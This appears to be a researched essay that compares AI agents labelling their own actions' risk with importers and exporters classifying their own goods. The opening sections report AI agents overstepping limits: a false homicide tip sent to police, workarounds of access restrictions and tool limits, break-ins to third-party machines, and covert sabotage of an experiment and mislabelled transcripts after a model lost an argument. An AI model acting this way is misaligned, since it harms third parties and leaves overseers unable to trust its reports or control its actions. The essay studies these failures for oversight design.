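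Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. One page had a police form for tips about an unsolved homicide, and the model submitted an invented sighting. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions." The police system marked the tip as spam. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude models also filed visa forms during tests.

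Submitting a web form is usually harmless. This submission was risky because a real police department would read it, and a definition based on the type of action would have missed that.

In other cases, Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and it used link shorteners to get around limits on its own web tool. Such restrictions are evidence about what the agent is allowed to do, so an agent that treats them as technical obstacles makes much the same mistake as Opus 4.7. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considered these cases much less severe than the break-ins.

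None of this evidence gives a miss rate. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no break-ins of similar severity beyond the four incidents, but most of those transcripts probably gave the model no comparable opportunity. In simulations where an automated auditor actively tried to provoke the same behaviour, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates are therefore probably higher than in ordinary use. The two newer models also did harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

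### Is any of this strategic?

An agent may label an action's risk too low because it misjudges the evidence (bias), because training has inclined it to keep going with the task (overeagerness), or because it recognises the higher risk and hides it (intent to mislead). Reassessing the risk in a new conversation helps against bias, and clear instructions about when to stop help against overeagerness, but a model that intends to mislead may defeat both.

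The evidence for bias is the strongest. In the code tests, models rated their own work more leniently even though doing so brought no obvious benefit. Khullar and colleagues consider these models very unlikely to be scheming and describe the effect as a kind of commitment to earlier output. A model can therefore err consistently towards the lower tier without any motive, so a one-sided pattern is weaker evidence of strategy in a model than in an importer.

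There is also good evidence that agents are overeager. Bonagiri and colleagues gave agents the option to quit a task. Mentioning this option raised the average safety score by 0.17 points out of 3. Telling agents that they must quit in certain situations, such as when they could not rule out negative consequences, raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03 points. GPT-5 quit 0.7% of tasks under the first prompt and 11.8% under the second, while Claude 4 Sonnet quit 34% and 72%. Bonagiri and colleagues attribute the weak effect of only mentioning the option to a "compulsion to act".

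Plaut saw the same tendency in open-weight models, which typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. He then trained four of them for safety, for helpfulness or for both, in various orders. Across all the versions, safer models were less helpful (R² = 0.77, meaning that a straight line accounts for 77% of the variation). The models did not learn the strategies in the training data that scored well on both, such as collecting information and then offering the user clear options. Plaut also found that 84% of the gains from safety training survived later training for helpfulness, so the tendency to act too soon can be corrected.

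Mythos 5 shows how such an inclination can get into a product. Anthropic trained two versions. One version's training included impossible tasks that earned a reward only if the model accepted failure. The other's left out those tasks and penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the tasks was a mistake that probably made the model less aligned. It has not separated that effect from the effect of penalising questions, but the penalty discouraged the model from asking during training, much as delays discourage importers from making honest declarations.

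A direct test of strategic labelling would vary what a HIGH label triggers while keeping the command and conversation the same. The label would pause the task for approval in half the runs and only add a line to a log in the other half. Bias alone should produce the same miss rate in both halves. If the miss rate were higher when the label paused the task, the model would be responding to what the label triggers. Researchers would still have to distinguish overeagerness from intent, perhaps by examining the model's reasoning.

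One of Anthropic's experiments comes fairly close to testing this, although it involved stopping instead of labelling. Researchers told the internal research model that it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. When they replayed the incident from the moment the model's original target went offline, it quit within four turns every time. When they replayed it from the model's later deliberation about whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in 40% of runs. In the actual incident, the model had no such exit and carried on. The new instructions offered a way out, named a condition that plainly applied and removed the penalty all at once, so the experiment cannot show how much the penalty mattered. The results of Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that naming the condition accounted for much of the effect.

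In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for doing so failed because of another configuration mistake, and the model ended up breaking into a third party's machine. Its repeated attempts to stop do not fit well with the idea that it was scheming.

The evidence for intent is weaker. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of the four incidents, and no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading. Two other results give some support for intent. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary follow-up question and in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note, though its answers generally shifted with the phrasing of the question. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words produced a "this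 is real" signal for 44 of the 234 actions in which the model had called its surroundings simulated. Those tools can produce false output, and Anthropic treats the signals as inconclusive. The private-note result is only slightly better evidence.

Some models deliberately deceive their operators under the right conditions. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations designed to find such failures. In one, an agent had objected to a training experiment and lost the argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and in one it reasoned that it should "intervene subtly" because its colleagues would restart a cancelled job. Kimi K2.6 made a hidden change in 1 of 20 runs, and ten other models made none in 200 runs. The report also describes agents mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened later. A model that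 can falsify a status report can presumably falsify a risk label too. But the agent in the training simulation was resisting work it objected to, which is a different motive from wanting to skip an approval prompt.

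## How often do importers misclassify goods, and how much of it is deliberate?

Importers have classified their own goods for decades, and a wrong tariff code often changes the duty owed. Researchers can therefore check whether codes are wrong more often when the error saves the importer more money. Such evidence about motive is still missing for AI agents.

### Choosing a code

Nearly 200 countries classify imports with the Harmonized System, a numbered list of goods. The first two digits of a code give the chapter, the first four the heading and the first six the subheading. Each country can add its own digits after these. Canadian codes have ten digits, and Canada uses the last four to set different duty rates and collect more detailed statistics, according to a guide from the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA). The Canadian tariff has 7,403 classes of goods, according to a report by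 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee.

Finding the right class can take legal skill, because notes in the tariff override the everyday names of things. A paring knife with a ceramic blade goes in chapter 69 with other ceramic articles, because a note to chapter 82, which covers other knives, excludes ceramic blades. Purolator International's *Incorrect Tariff Classification Codes* takes this example from the US International Trade Commission and adds that a screw could fall under screws or under parts of motor vehicles.

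The official wording doesn't help much. In *Reversing the trend*, Kappler gives the example of a woman's raincoat in rubberised cotton, which belongs under "Other garments, of the type described in subheadings 6202.11 to 6202.19". He also typed "paper shredder" into the search tools of nine organisations, including the US, British and EU authorities. Only UPS's tool included the correct code among its suggestions, and another tool returned 1,000 wrong codes. Kappler was arguing for a commercial classification tool and the searches date from around 2011, but his results show how an importer could try to find the right code and fail.

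Neighbouring codes can carry very different duties because governments use tariffs to protect particular producers, and the protection covers some products but not similar ones. Canada, for example, protects its dairy farmers. An importer who declares a frozen dessert as ordinary edible ice, under 2105.00.10, pays little or no duty. If the dessert belongs under 2105.00.92, the duty can reach 277%, or $277,000 on a $100,000 shipment. The two codes differ only in their last two digits, and the products may look and taste alike.

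Officials sometimes need a laboratory test to classify a product. At a 2017 parliamentary hearing, the CBSA's president, John Ossowski, said his officers had to sample imported milk proteins because the duty depended on whether the protein content reached about 85% (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #78 for Public Accounts in the 42nd Parliament*). Officers are unlikely to notice a false declaration about such a product just by looking at it.

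### How often the code is wrong

In 2010, Canada's Auditor General reported that importers had misclassified one in three entry lines (the individual products listed on a customs declaration). Kappler repeats the figure without saying how the auditors chose the lines. The figure applies to Canadian imports as a whole only if they chose lines at random, rather than from goods already under suspicion.

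Many wrong codes cost the treasury nothing, because close to 70% of Canadian tariff items were duty-free under the standard rates in 2015. An importer who picks the neighbouring code by mistake often owes no duty under either code. Kappler extrapolates from the Canadian audits to other countries, and the underpayment in his table works out at about 2.5% of the duties collected in every country listed. When newspapers attached a figure of $2 billion to the 2010 audit, Munroe (2010), a CBSA vice-president, called it "a simplistic extrapolation from the data" in *Letter to the Editor*, though she conceded that the agency's system was inadequate.

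*Customs Duties*, a 2017 report by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, gave the next widely quoted figure. It reported that importers had misclassified about 20% of the specific goods that the CBSA had checked. The parliamentary committee's account puts the figure at more than 20% over 15 years and explains that the agency used both random and targeted audits. Because the figure combines the two, it is an error rate for the goods that officials chose to examine. The rate for all imports is probably lower, but this figure doesn't show by how much. The drop from a third to a fifth also doesn't show that importers improved, since the two samples may have covered quite different goods.

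The CBSA's *Trade Compliance Verifications* (2021) states that the agency uses random audits to measure compliance rates and chooses targeted audits by risk. But Ossowski told the 2017 hearing that estimating the total loss would take "an unaffordable number" of random audits, and that the agency had been shifting towards targeted ones.

The agency's recent results come from targeted audits. CBSA's *Trade compliance verification* lists them by product, and the table below gives the latest round for goods suspected of having the wrong tariff code. All Canadian amounts here are in Canadian dollars, and those in the table include sales tax, interest and penalties.

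| Goods | Duty under the suspected correct code | Cases closed | Cases in error | Total assessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bags | Up to 11% | 28 | 89% | $1.0 million |
| LED lamps | 7% | 17 | 82% | $2.0 million |
| Frozen desserts | Up to 277% | 31 | 61% | $57.1 million |
| Gloves | Up to 18% | 20 | 50% | $0.5 million |
| Spent fowl (old laying hens) | "Very high" | 19 | 26% | $196.0 million |

The agency picked these companies because it suspected them, so the 89% is not the share of bags that importers misclassify. Each case also covers one company's imports over a period, normally a year, and can count as in error even if many of the entries were right.

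Spent fowl has the lowest error rate in the table but by far the largest dollar total. Five cases produced $196 million, or about $39 million each, compared with roughly $52,000 for each faulty glove case. This lends some support to Ossowski's complaint. A modest random sample could estimate how often importers get codes wrong but could easily miss the few companies that account for most of the money.

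Another limitation of these CBSA audits is that they look for underpaid duty, so their results can't show how often importers make the opposite mistake and overpay. According to PwC's *Are your goods on the list?* (2026), which covers the July 2026 list, the main classification problem is importers using codes that are duty-free or carry a lower duty.

U.S. Customs and Border Protection set up its compliance measurement framework in 1995. As CBP described the method, it drew a stratified random sample by dividing all imports into groups, based on factors such as risk and past compliance, and sampling from each one. It then weighted the results to represent every import transaction. Unlike the Canadian figures, the resulting error rate applies to the country's imports generally.

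US enforcement totals are easier to find but much harder to interpret. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Updates Customs Enforcement Statistics* reports 465 completed audits in fiscal 2025, up from 417 the year before. Collections from audits doubled, from $117.7 million to $235.5 million. The doubling doesn't show that importers made more mistakes, because tariffs had risen steeply and the same mistake cost more. Another law-firm article, *US Customs and Border Protection Ramping Up as Trade Enforcement Pressures Mount*, puts the money recovered through reviews of import paperwork at nearly $26 billion by the end of June 2025. Those reviews cover value and unpaid fees as well as classification.

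### The Canadian audit

The 2017 audit is unusually useful because it describes what happened to declarations after importers filed them. In fiscal year 2015–16, the CBSA's targeted audits found that importers should have paid $42 million more, about half of it because of misclassification. Canada collected about $5.4 billion in customs duties that year, so the misclassification officials found was worth around 0.4% of that.

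That is a minimum, probably well below the true figure. The agency had not estimated the overall value of the errors. It did estimate that each additional compliance officer could have identified unpaid duties, taxes and interest worth 4 to 11 times the officer's salary, which suggests that the existing staff were missing a lot of unpaid money.

Officials also had little to check the codes against. The Auditor General's staff compared the tariff numbers in 2.5 million import records from early 2016 with the importers' descriptions of the goods. Among forms with one description and one number, 74% had a description too vague to tell whether the number was right. Brokers handled 68% of transactions, but the agency did not assess how accurate individual brokers were. The average penalty was $151. Canada has since raised its penalties, according to Purolator International's *Canada Tightens Customs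 Procedures Increases Penalties After Audit Report* (2019).

Importers also had up to four years to change their declarations. In 2014–15, they made about 200,000 amendments that produced refunds, worth $136 million in total, but only about 20,000 that produced payments to the agency, worth $55 million. Michael Ferguson, the Auditor General, told the hearing that a change made after four years is difficult to check because the goods have been sold and used, and may no longer exist.

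Ferguson was also suspicious of the payments. An importer could declare a low-duty code, keep the money for up to four years and then admit the misclassification. According to openparliament.ca, he suggested, "to be totally cynical", that some importers were managing their float, using the unpaid duty as a free loan.

Honest error is a more plausible explanation than the ten-to-one ratio suggests. Ossowski told the committee that importers had to supply documents to get a refund, and that a misclassification could leave the importer owing money, leave the agency owing money, or make no difference. Suppose that importers made equal numbers of honest errors in both directions. A company that hires a consultant to review its old entries will claim its overpayments first, since those refunds pay the consultant's fee. This would produce many refund claims without any deliberate misclassification.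 The sums are consistent with this explanation. The average refund was $680, which looks more like routine bookkeeping than a scheme, and the average payment was $2,750.

The innocent explanation is a weaker excuse for the missing payments. C.H. Robinson's *Recent Trade & Tariff Perspectives* notes that the law doesn't require importers to claim refunds when they overpay. These optional corrections outnumbered the ones that cost importers money by ten to one. Many importers who looked hard for overpayments must also have found underpayments, or deliberately avoided finding them. Such avoidance is neither an honest mistake nor quite a lie, and the amendment figures can't distinguish it from either.

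The Auditor General's staff compared two sets of government records and estimated that importers of dairy, poultry, beef and eggs had escaped $168 million in duties in 2015, four times what the border agency's targeted audits found in 2015–16. Canada lets in limited quantities of these goods at a low duty, and importers need a permit to get that rate. The trade ministry kept the permitted volumes in one computer system and the border agency kept the actual volumes in another, but officials rarely compared the two. These importers had claimed a low rate they weren't entitled to, which is a different fault from naming the wrong product. The same method would catch wrong product codes if someone other than the importer had recorded what was in the shipment.

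### How economists look for intent

Someone else usually has. When goods cross a border, the exporting country records them as well, and the exporter has no reason to lie about the importer's duty. Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, compared Hong Kong's records of what it exported to China in 1998 with China's records of what it imported from Hong Kong. They did this for 1,663 products and defined an evasion gap for each:

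gap = log(exports recorded by Hong Kong) − log(imports recorded by China)

If both sides record a product perfectly, the gap is zero. Clerical errors will push it up for some products and down for others, but they shouldn't depend on the tax rate. Fisman and Wei therefore estimated how the gap changed with China's tax on each product (tariff plus value-added tax). Each additional percentage point of tax was associated with a gap about 3% wider. If one product's tax rate was ten points higher than another's, the share of its true imports that appeared in China's records would be about 26% lower.

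The gap could widen because importers understated the value of the goods, left some out, or declared them as something else. To isolate mislabelling, Fisman and Wei also accounted for the average tax on similar products, meaning the others under the same four-digit heading. An importer gains more from mislabelling a product when similar products are taxed less. With a product's own tax held constant, the gap was 3% to 4.6% wider for each percentage point less tax on similar products.

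Fisman and Wei also checked quantities. Suppose Hong Kong ships 100 machines of a high-tax type and 100 of a low-tax type, and China records 80 and 120. No machines were hidden, but 20 high-tax machines were declared as the low-tax type. They found roughly this pattern across the data. They saw no sign that importers under-reported total quantities, but goods were missing from high-tax codes when neighbouring codes had lower taxes.

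Furniture is the clearest case. In 1996, tax rates within a four-digit furniture heading differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the evasion gap was 64% higher for the products with the highest rates than for those with the lowest. China made its furniture rates uniform in 1997, and the difference shrank to about 3%. Seats and seat parts were as easy to confuse after the reform as before it, so honest confusion can't explain the change. This is close to the test proposed earlier for AI agents, in which the command stays the same and only the consequence of a HIGH label changes. An agent's developer could run a randomized version of that test at any time, without waiting for a policy change as economists had to.

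The data have a serious weakness because Chinese customs sometimes recorded goods forwarded through Hong Kong as Hong Kong's own. Hong Kong forwarded more than five times as much to China from other places as it exported itself. For the average product, China recorded more imports from Hong Kong than Hong Kong recorded exports to China. Fisman and Wei argue that these errors should not be correlated with tax rates, because the tax is the same either way. This is reasonable, and their results held when they excluded the most affected products and, more weakly, when they looked only at changes between 1997 and 1998.

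A link between misclassification and tax rates shows that importers respond to the incentive, but not how much of the misclassification is deliberate. Some importers surely lie. However, importers who correct only the mistakes that cost them money would produce much the same pattern. They would correct accidental overpayments on high-tax products and leave accidental underpayments, and the difference would disappear once the rates became equal. Totals for a whole product also can't show which importers were responsible.

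If the share of goods that importers declare correctly falls by 3% for each extra percentage point of tax, as this estimate implies, revenue is proportional to *t* × e^(−3*t*), where *t* is the tax rate, and peaks at *t* = 1/3, or 33%. China's average rate was 36%, so by this reckoning a further increase would have brought in less money even if nobody bought fewer goods. Making a strict tier stricter can likewise reduce the amount of control it delivers, because importers misdeclare more of its goods as belonging to a less strict tier.

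### One container, two declarations

*Containing Tariff Evasion* (Anne, Chalendard and colleagues, 2023) compares records of individual shipments rather than whole products. French exporters and Malagasy importers often write the same container identification number on their declarations, so the researchers could match the two sets of records for 2014–2016 and see how each side had described the contents of the same container. They also had accurate figures for transport costs, which importers usually include in the declared value and exporters leave out.

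Disagreement was common. Only half of the containers had the same set of products on both declarations. But just 19% had a misclassification towards products with lower tariffs, and most of the misclassifications made no difference to the tariff rate. On these figures, at most about two-fifths of the containers with mismatched products could reflect an attempt to save duty by changing the code, and some of those will have been honest mistakes. (A switch that leaves the tariff alone may still avoid a permit or a safety rule, which the study did not measure.)

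In over two-fifths of the containers, the importer reported values in a way that raised the tariff bill above what the French figures implied. A firm trying to minimise its duty would not do that, and Anne and colleagues take it as evidence that a large share of importers do not choose their declarations strategically.

If importers had declared everything as the French exporters did, Madagascar's tariff revenue from this trade would have been 24% higher. Misclassification accounted for about a third of the loss and undervaluation for the rest. Both became more common as tariffs rose, especially for large shipments, where the importer had more to gain. Five importers caused three-quarters of the loss, and they were not among the biggest importers. So although most wrong codes in this trade were probably innocent, a few firms probably caused most of the lost revenue deliberately.

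These results also cast doubt on Kappler's extrapolation. His table puts Madagascar's losses from misclassification at about 2.5% of duties collected, the same rate as for every other country, while these results imply 8% (a third of 24%). The two figures cover different years and different trade, but the gap is wide enough to discourage applying one country's error rate to another.

The French declaration is an imperfect benchmark, since French exporters also make mistakes and have less reason to be careful about a tariff they don't pay. The sample also leaves out goods shipped outside containers and containers with no number on the declaration. French exports with a container number made up 76% of the weight shipped to Madagascar but only 28% of the value. Because every shipment came from France, the study could not detect importers who lied about where their goods came from.

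Malagasy inspectors' corrections to declared values reduced the losses by only 1.8%. Anne and colleagues found that the identities of the importing and exporting firms predicted discrepancies better than the type of product did, so a list of past offenders would have been a good guide to whom to inspect. This approach doesn't transfer well to AI agents. Importers differ, and a few dishonest ones can do most of the damage, but copies of the same model share the same tendencies, so there may be no small group of culprits to find. Errors are more likely to cluster in particular kinds of task.

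### When tariffs jump

In 2018, the United States raised tariffs on imports, and several of its trading partners retaliated with tariffs on American goods. In *Estimating Tax-Dependent Compliance*, Bibler, Gao and colleagues (2026) used the retaliation to estimate how much of a tariff importers actually pay. They relied on buyers' behaviour because comparing two countries' records shows how evasion changes with the tariff but not how much evasion there is, since the records would differ somewhat even with no tariff.

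When changes in fossil fuel costs made some American products more expensive to produce, foreign buyers cut the quantity they bought by an estimated 1.7% for each 1% rise in price. That estimate can be used to infer how much of a tariff buyers pay. If a tariff that should raise the price by 10% cuts purchases by 17%, buyers are paying all of it. If purchases fall by only 9%, buyers are behaving as though they paid about 53% of it.

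The data covered monthly US exports to China, Canada, Mexico, the European Union, Turkey and Russia from January 2017 to January 2020. Average tariffs on the affected products rose from about 6% to 20%. Estimated compliance, the share of the official tariff that importers effectively paid, fell from 78% to 53%. Each additional percentage point of tariff lowered compliance by one to two percentage points. The decline cost the retaliating governments about $3.5 billion in 2019.

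A good part of that was legal. Importers can reclaim duty on parts that they later export inside finished goods, or keep goods in special zones where no duty is due. Compliance was lower for intermediate goods, which qualify for these schemes more often, and this is consistent with importers using them. But compliance was also much lower for goods that vary in design and quality than for standardised goods, whose market price a customs officer can look up and for which compliance was close to complete. That looks more like false declaration. The method cannot show how much of the total was legal and how much was false declaration, let alone how much was misclassification.

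Blocking one kind of evasion may just lead importers to use another. Javorcik and Narciso, cited by Bibler and colleagues, studied countries that joined the World Trade Organization and had to adopt its rules on valuing imports. Importers then under-reported prices less but misclassified products and understated quantities more, and overall evasion did not change.

When the US raised tariffs in 2025, importers paid only about half the official rates that year, according to an analysis by Gopinath and Neiman that Bibler and colleagues cite. The reasons included gaps in enforcement, exemptions, the North American trade agreement, and goods already at sea when the tariffs took effect. Importers also legally saved an estimated $6.5 billion in the first months by buying early and changing suppliers.

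Some of the evasion was plainly deliberate. Bloomberg Law's *China's $112 Billion Cargo Gap Shows Peak US Tariff Evasion* (2026) describes offers sent by WhatsApp and email to move goods from China to the United States without paying the tariffs. The president of a century-old lawn-mower company had received some and suspected that his competitors were accepting them.

The $112 billion in the headline is weak evidence of misclassification, though. If an importer declares a Chinese garden tool under the wrong code, its value still counts towards total imports from China, and the two countries' totals still agree. A gap in the totals has to come from something else, such as understated values, goods whose declared origin changed on the way, or differences in how and when each country records a shipment.

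Rerouting became more attractive because the tariff now depended heavily on where goods came from. An importer who sends Chinese goods through a third country and declares them as that country's products can use the correct product code and still avoid the duty. Juno Logistics' *Rising Duty Evasion Signals Increased CBP Enforcement* cites an estimate by the analytics firm Altana that rerouting costs the United States $38 billion in revenue. The estimate excludes misclassification and undervaluation, which Altana treats as separate methods.

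US customs has caught more evasion through rerouting, misclassification and undervaluation. HSToday's *CBP Uncovers Record $1 Billion in Duty Evasion* reports that investigations under the Enforce and Protect Act found more than $1 billion in unpaid duties, about 300% above the programme's annual average. The act covers special duties on unfairly cheap or subsidised foreign goods, so it applies to only part of the new tariffs. The total combines all three kinds of evasion and comes from cases that investigators had reason to open.

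Canada's retaliatory surtaxes on American goods in 2025 show how hard it is to judge motive when a tax is new. The CBSA has closed 237 audits of companies that imported goods subject to one of the 25% surtaxes, and found errors in 177 of them, or 75%. It assessed $17.1 million, an average of about $97,000 per company in error. That is enough to tempt an importer, but the government wrote the list of taxed goods in a hurry, during a trade dispute in which the rules kept changing, and many of those companies may simply have missed an item on the list.

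## What happens when exporters classify their own products?

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, controls exports of commercial goods that could also have military, terrorist or weapons-proliferation uses. It lets exporters classify these goods themselves. The classification determines whether the exporter needs a licence, so a wrong one can put a sensitive product into the hands of a foreign army.

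### From product to licence

The Bureau's rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations, includes a long catalogue of sensitive items called the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a five-character control number. Thermal cameras, for example, come under 6A003, where 6 is the category for sensors and lasers, A is the group for equipment, and 003 is the entry. BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 774* tells exporters to search in this order:

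1. Check the US Munitions List, which covers military goods. If the product is on it, the State Department's stricter rules apply and the search ends.
2. Pick the likely category (there are ten) and the product group within it (there are five, including materials, software and technology).
3. Look first at the entries for military and spacecraft items, because these override all the others. They include catch-all entries for parts "specially designed" for such items, a term whose definition first catches a broad range of parts and then releases some of them.
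4. Read the other entries in the product group from the beginning.
5. If no entry in any category describes the product, label it EAR99, the residual class.

The exporter then works out whether the shipment needs a licence. Each entry gives the reasons for control, and a country chart shows which of those reasons require a licence for each destination. The United States controls 6A003 cameras for national security and regional stability, so a shipment to China needs a licence.

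Whether an export needs a licence also depends on the buyer. The International Trade Administration warns exporters that some people and organisations can receive goods only under licence, even goods that would normally need none. The best-known government list of such buyers is the Entity List. In January 2026, the German engineering company Exyte agreed to pay $1.5 million after its Shanghai affiliate caused the transfer of more than 800 items, including flowmeters and pressure transmitters, to a factory of SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker on the list. Edwards (2026), in *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape*, concludes from the case that even EAR99 goods are not automatically low-risk. Classifying the items correctly would not have helped Exyte, because the risk came from the customer rather than the product.

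### Starting from EAR99

Most commercial products are EAR99, according to BIS's *Export Control Classification Number*. An exporter who labels everything EAR99 will therefore usually be right but will miss every controlled product, just as an agent that labels every action low-risk will miss every high-risk one.

The official order of search puts EAR99, the low tier, last, so an exporter who gives up halfway has no classification and has to go back and finish. But an exporter who starts from EAR99 and looks for reasons to change it already has an answer, and every entry left unread leaves the product in the low tier. The errors therefore all put products in too low a tier, even if the exporter is merely busy. The label is the same whether someone read fifty entries or none, so an auditor would need the exporter's notes to tell the difference.

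An article on JD Supra criticises some organisations for using EAR99 as a default to avoid regulatory burdens. It says even sophisticated organisations classify as quickly as possible, with staff who may lack the skills. According to the article, the acting head of the State Department office that controls military exports said his office had received nearly 600 voluntary self-disclosures (firms' reports of their own violations) in a year. He said the vast majority involved hardware or technical data that the exporter had misclassified. Misclassification is therefore a common reason for self-disclosure, but we can't tell how common it is among all classifications without knowing how many were correct.

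In December 2014, Photonics Industries, a laser manufacturer on Long Island, sent 25 laser systems to China without a licence. The company classified them in its paperwork as EAR99, the default category, but they belonged under entry 6A005, which the United States controls for national security and anti-terrorism reasons. It had not asked the Bureau for a classification. The company settled for $350,000 in May 2021.

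Baker Botts' *Product Misclassification Results In Laser Manufacturer Settling With BIS* describes the label as a mistake. But according to the Bureau, Photonics knew the lasers were going to China and had its freight forwarder declare Hong Kong as the final destination at the customer's request. A firm willing to misstate the destination might also misstate the product, but salespeople who go along with a customer's odd request may never have checked the control list. The settlement doesn't establish which happened. The penalty also covered a later shipment of a laser that Photonics had correctly labelled EAR99 but sent to a university on the Entity List.

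### Asking someone else

An exporter that doesn't trust its own judgement can ask the manufacturer, and BIS keeps a table of companies that have volunteered to share their classifications. This is sensible for a reseller, who may know little about the product. But control list entries change, so BIS advises checking the manufacturer's answer against the current list. If the manufacturer's classification is wrong, every reseller who copies it repeats the error.

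The exporter can also request an official classification from the Bureau by submitting the product's details online. This is export control's counterpart to an advance ruling, in which the authority classifies an item before anyone trades it. Baker Botts recommends making a request when a firm has reviewed the product at length and still lacks confidence in its answer, but a firm that is confident in a wrong answer has no reason to make one.

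Under a separate arrangement for encryption products, exporters may classify many of them without a ruling but must send the government an annual report of those they have self-classified. OCR's *EAR TableOfContents 2021* (2020) lists the report among the supplements to the regulations, along with a technical questionnaire for encryption items. The report does not delay shipments, so some products may have been abroad for months before officials receive it. It does give officials a list of products whose classifications they can question without waiting for a suspicious export.

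An official decision depends on the accuracy of the facts behind it. FLIR Systems, an Oregon maker of thermal cameras, wanted the government to decide that a new heat-sensing chip came under the Commerce Department's rules rather than the stricter military ones. Officials worried that buyers might divert the chip to other uses. According to a BIS press release (2021), FLIR told them that it had designed the chip specifically for commercial smartphones. Internally, the company was considering other markets and had developed plans to use the chip in tiny military reconnaissance drones. It later sold cameras containing the chip to a Norwegian defence customer for such drones. FLIR also told officials that the chip had a new kind of anti-tamper encryption, which it never successfully developed.

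The Bureau alleged that FLIR made these inaccurate or incomplete statements between November 2012 and December 2013. It called the violation egregious, although FLIR had disclosed it voluntarily, and settled for $307,922. Officials made the final decision, but they relied on FLIR for information about its plans and its unfinished technology. A person who approves an AI agent's command after reading the agent's own summary is in much the same position as those officials.

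Under BIS's *Part 764*, which defines violations and sanctions, an exporter's statements to the government remain in effect until the exporter corrects them. If a material fact or intention changes, the exporter must notify the Bureau in writing immediately. A firm that honestly intended a chip for smartphones would therefore have to notify the Bureau once it started planning for the chip's use in drones. This duty is stricter than having to classify the product correctly at the outset, and harder to enforce, because outsiders can't see a change of plan.

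### Deciding that the rules don't apply

For goods made abroad, the exporter has to decide whether US rules cover the product at all. If it wrongly decides they don't, the product ships without a licence, just as it would with a wrong EAR99 label. This error may be harder to catch, because the product doesn't have to pass through an American port.

FLIR shipped camera parts from California to Sweden, where its affiliate built them into cameras and exported some to China. Under the rule for those exports, a foreign-made product is subject to US control if controlled American content exceeds 25% of its value. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Teledyne FLIR LLC*, issued in February 2026, FLIR undervalued the American content for years. For camera kits, it counted only the sensor and left out the electronics and mechanical parts that came with it. For camera cores, it left out the lens even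 when the core had shipped with one, on the theory that the lens alone would be EAR99. BIS holds that the exporter must value the whole product as it left the United States.

The same order describes another way to get below 25%. In 2018, FLIR and a Chinese drone manufacturer were developing a camera for civilian drones, and they negotiated a "market collaboration fee". The fee raised the price of the finished camera, which reduced the American share of its value. Some invented figures show how both methods work.

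| Calculation | American content | Price of finished camera | American share | Under US rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core without lens | $300 | $1,400 | 21% | No |
| Core with lens (correct) | $400 | $1,400 | 29% | Yes |
| Core with lens, price raised by a $300 fee | $400 | $1,700 | 24% | No |

The Bureau treated the undervaluation as nine ordinary violations and the fee as evasion, which requires intent. It had unusually good evidence of motive. The companies had used a profit share for the previous model, and the order describes the new fee as "designed in part" to bring the American content below the threshold. Without that history, the last row of the table would look like an ordinary price negotiation.

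FLIR's new owner, Teledyne, settled for $1 million and admitted the conduct. The settlement also covered missing records and eight shipments to a Hong Kong address on the Entity List. Teledyne had asked its screening-software vendor in 2024 whether the software would flag the newly listed addresses, and the vendor replied that it was working on this. An employee first noticed an alert in February 2025, after all eight shipments had left.

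Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, made a more expensive error about which rules applied. It shipped machines to its South Korean subsidiary for further assembly and testing, then on to SMIC without a licence. Its trade staff had concluded that a machine "substantially transformed" in Korea was no longer American. That test comes from customs law, and the Bureau responded that the phrase "does not appear anywhere in the EAR". In February 2026 the company and its subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million, the second-highest penalty the Bureau had ever imposed. The settlement also included two annual audits and further staff training, as Edwards reports. Applied Materials had experienced staff and written reasoning, which shows that neither guarantees a correct label.

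Some foreign-made goods come under US export control because the factory equipment that made them is a product of American technology, even if the goods contain nothing American. Bosch, the German engineering group, misread this rule. *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) describes how two Bosch subsidiaries sold about $72 million of sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei between September 2020 and September 2024. The sensors had ordinary uses in phones and cars. Bosch's US export-control team had two employees at the time. Other companies wrote to Bosch several times about the rule, and one mentioned a $300 million penalty against the disk-drive maker Seagate for breaking it. Bosch's staff overlooked the warnings and kept to their mistaken reading.

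The Justice Department found no wilful conduct by Bosch, but the company's profitable error went on for four years despite outside reminders. Somebody would probably have looked into it sooner if it had cost Bosch sales. A similar pattern arises when importers correct only the errors that cost them duty, and it can happen without any intent to deceive.

### How the Bureau sets a penalty

The basic violation in Part 764 does not require intent. An exporter who ships without a required licence has broken the rules, even if the mistake was honest. Evasion does require intent, and criminal liability, which carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, requires wilfulness. Strict liability makes cases much easier to bring and lets the Bureau settle most of them without establishing why a product was misclassified, so the published record is a poor guide to how much misclassification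 is deliberate.

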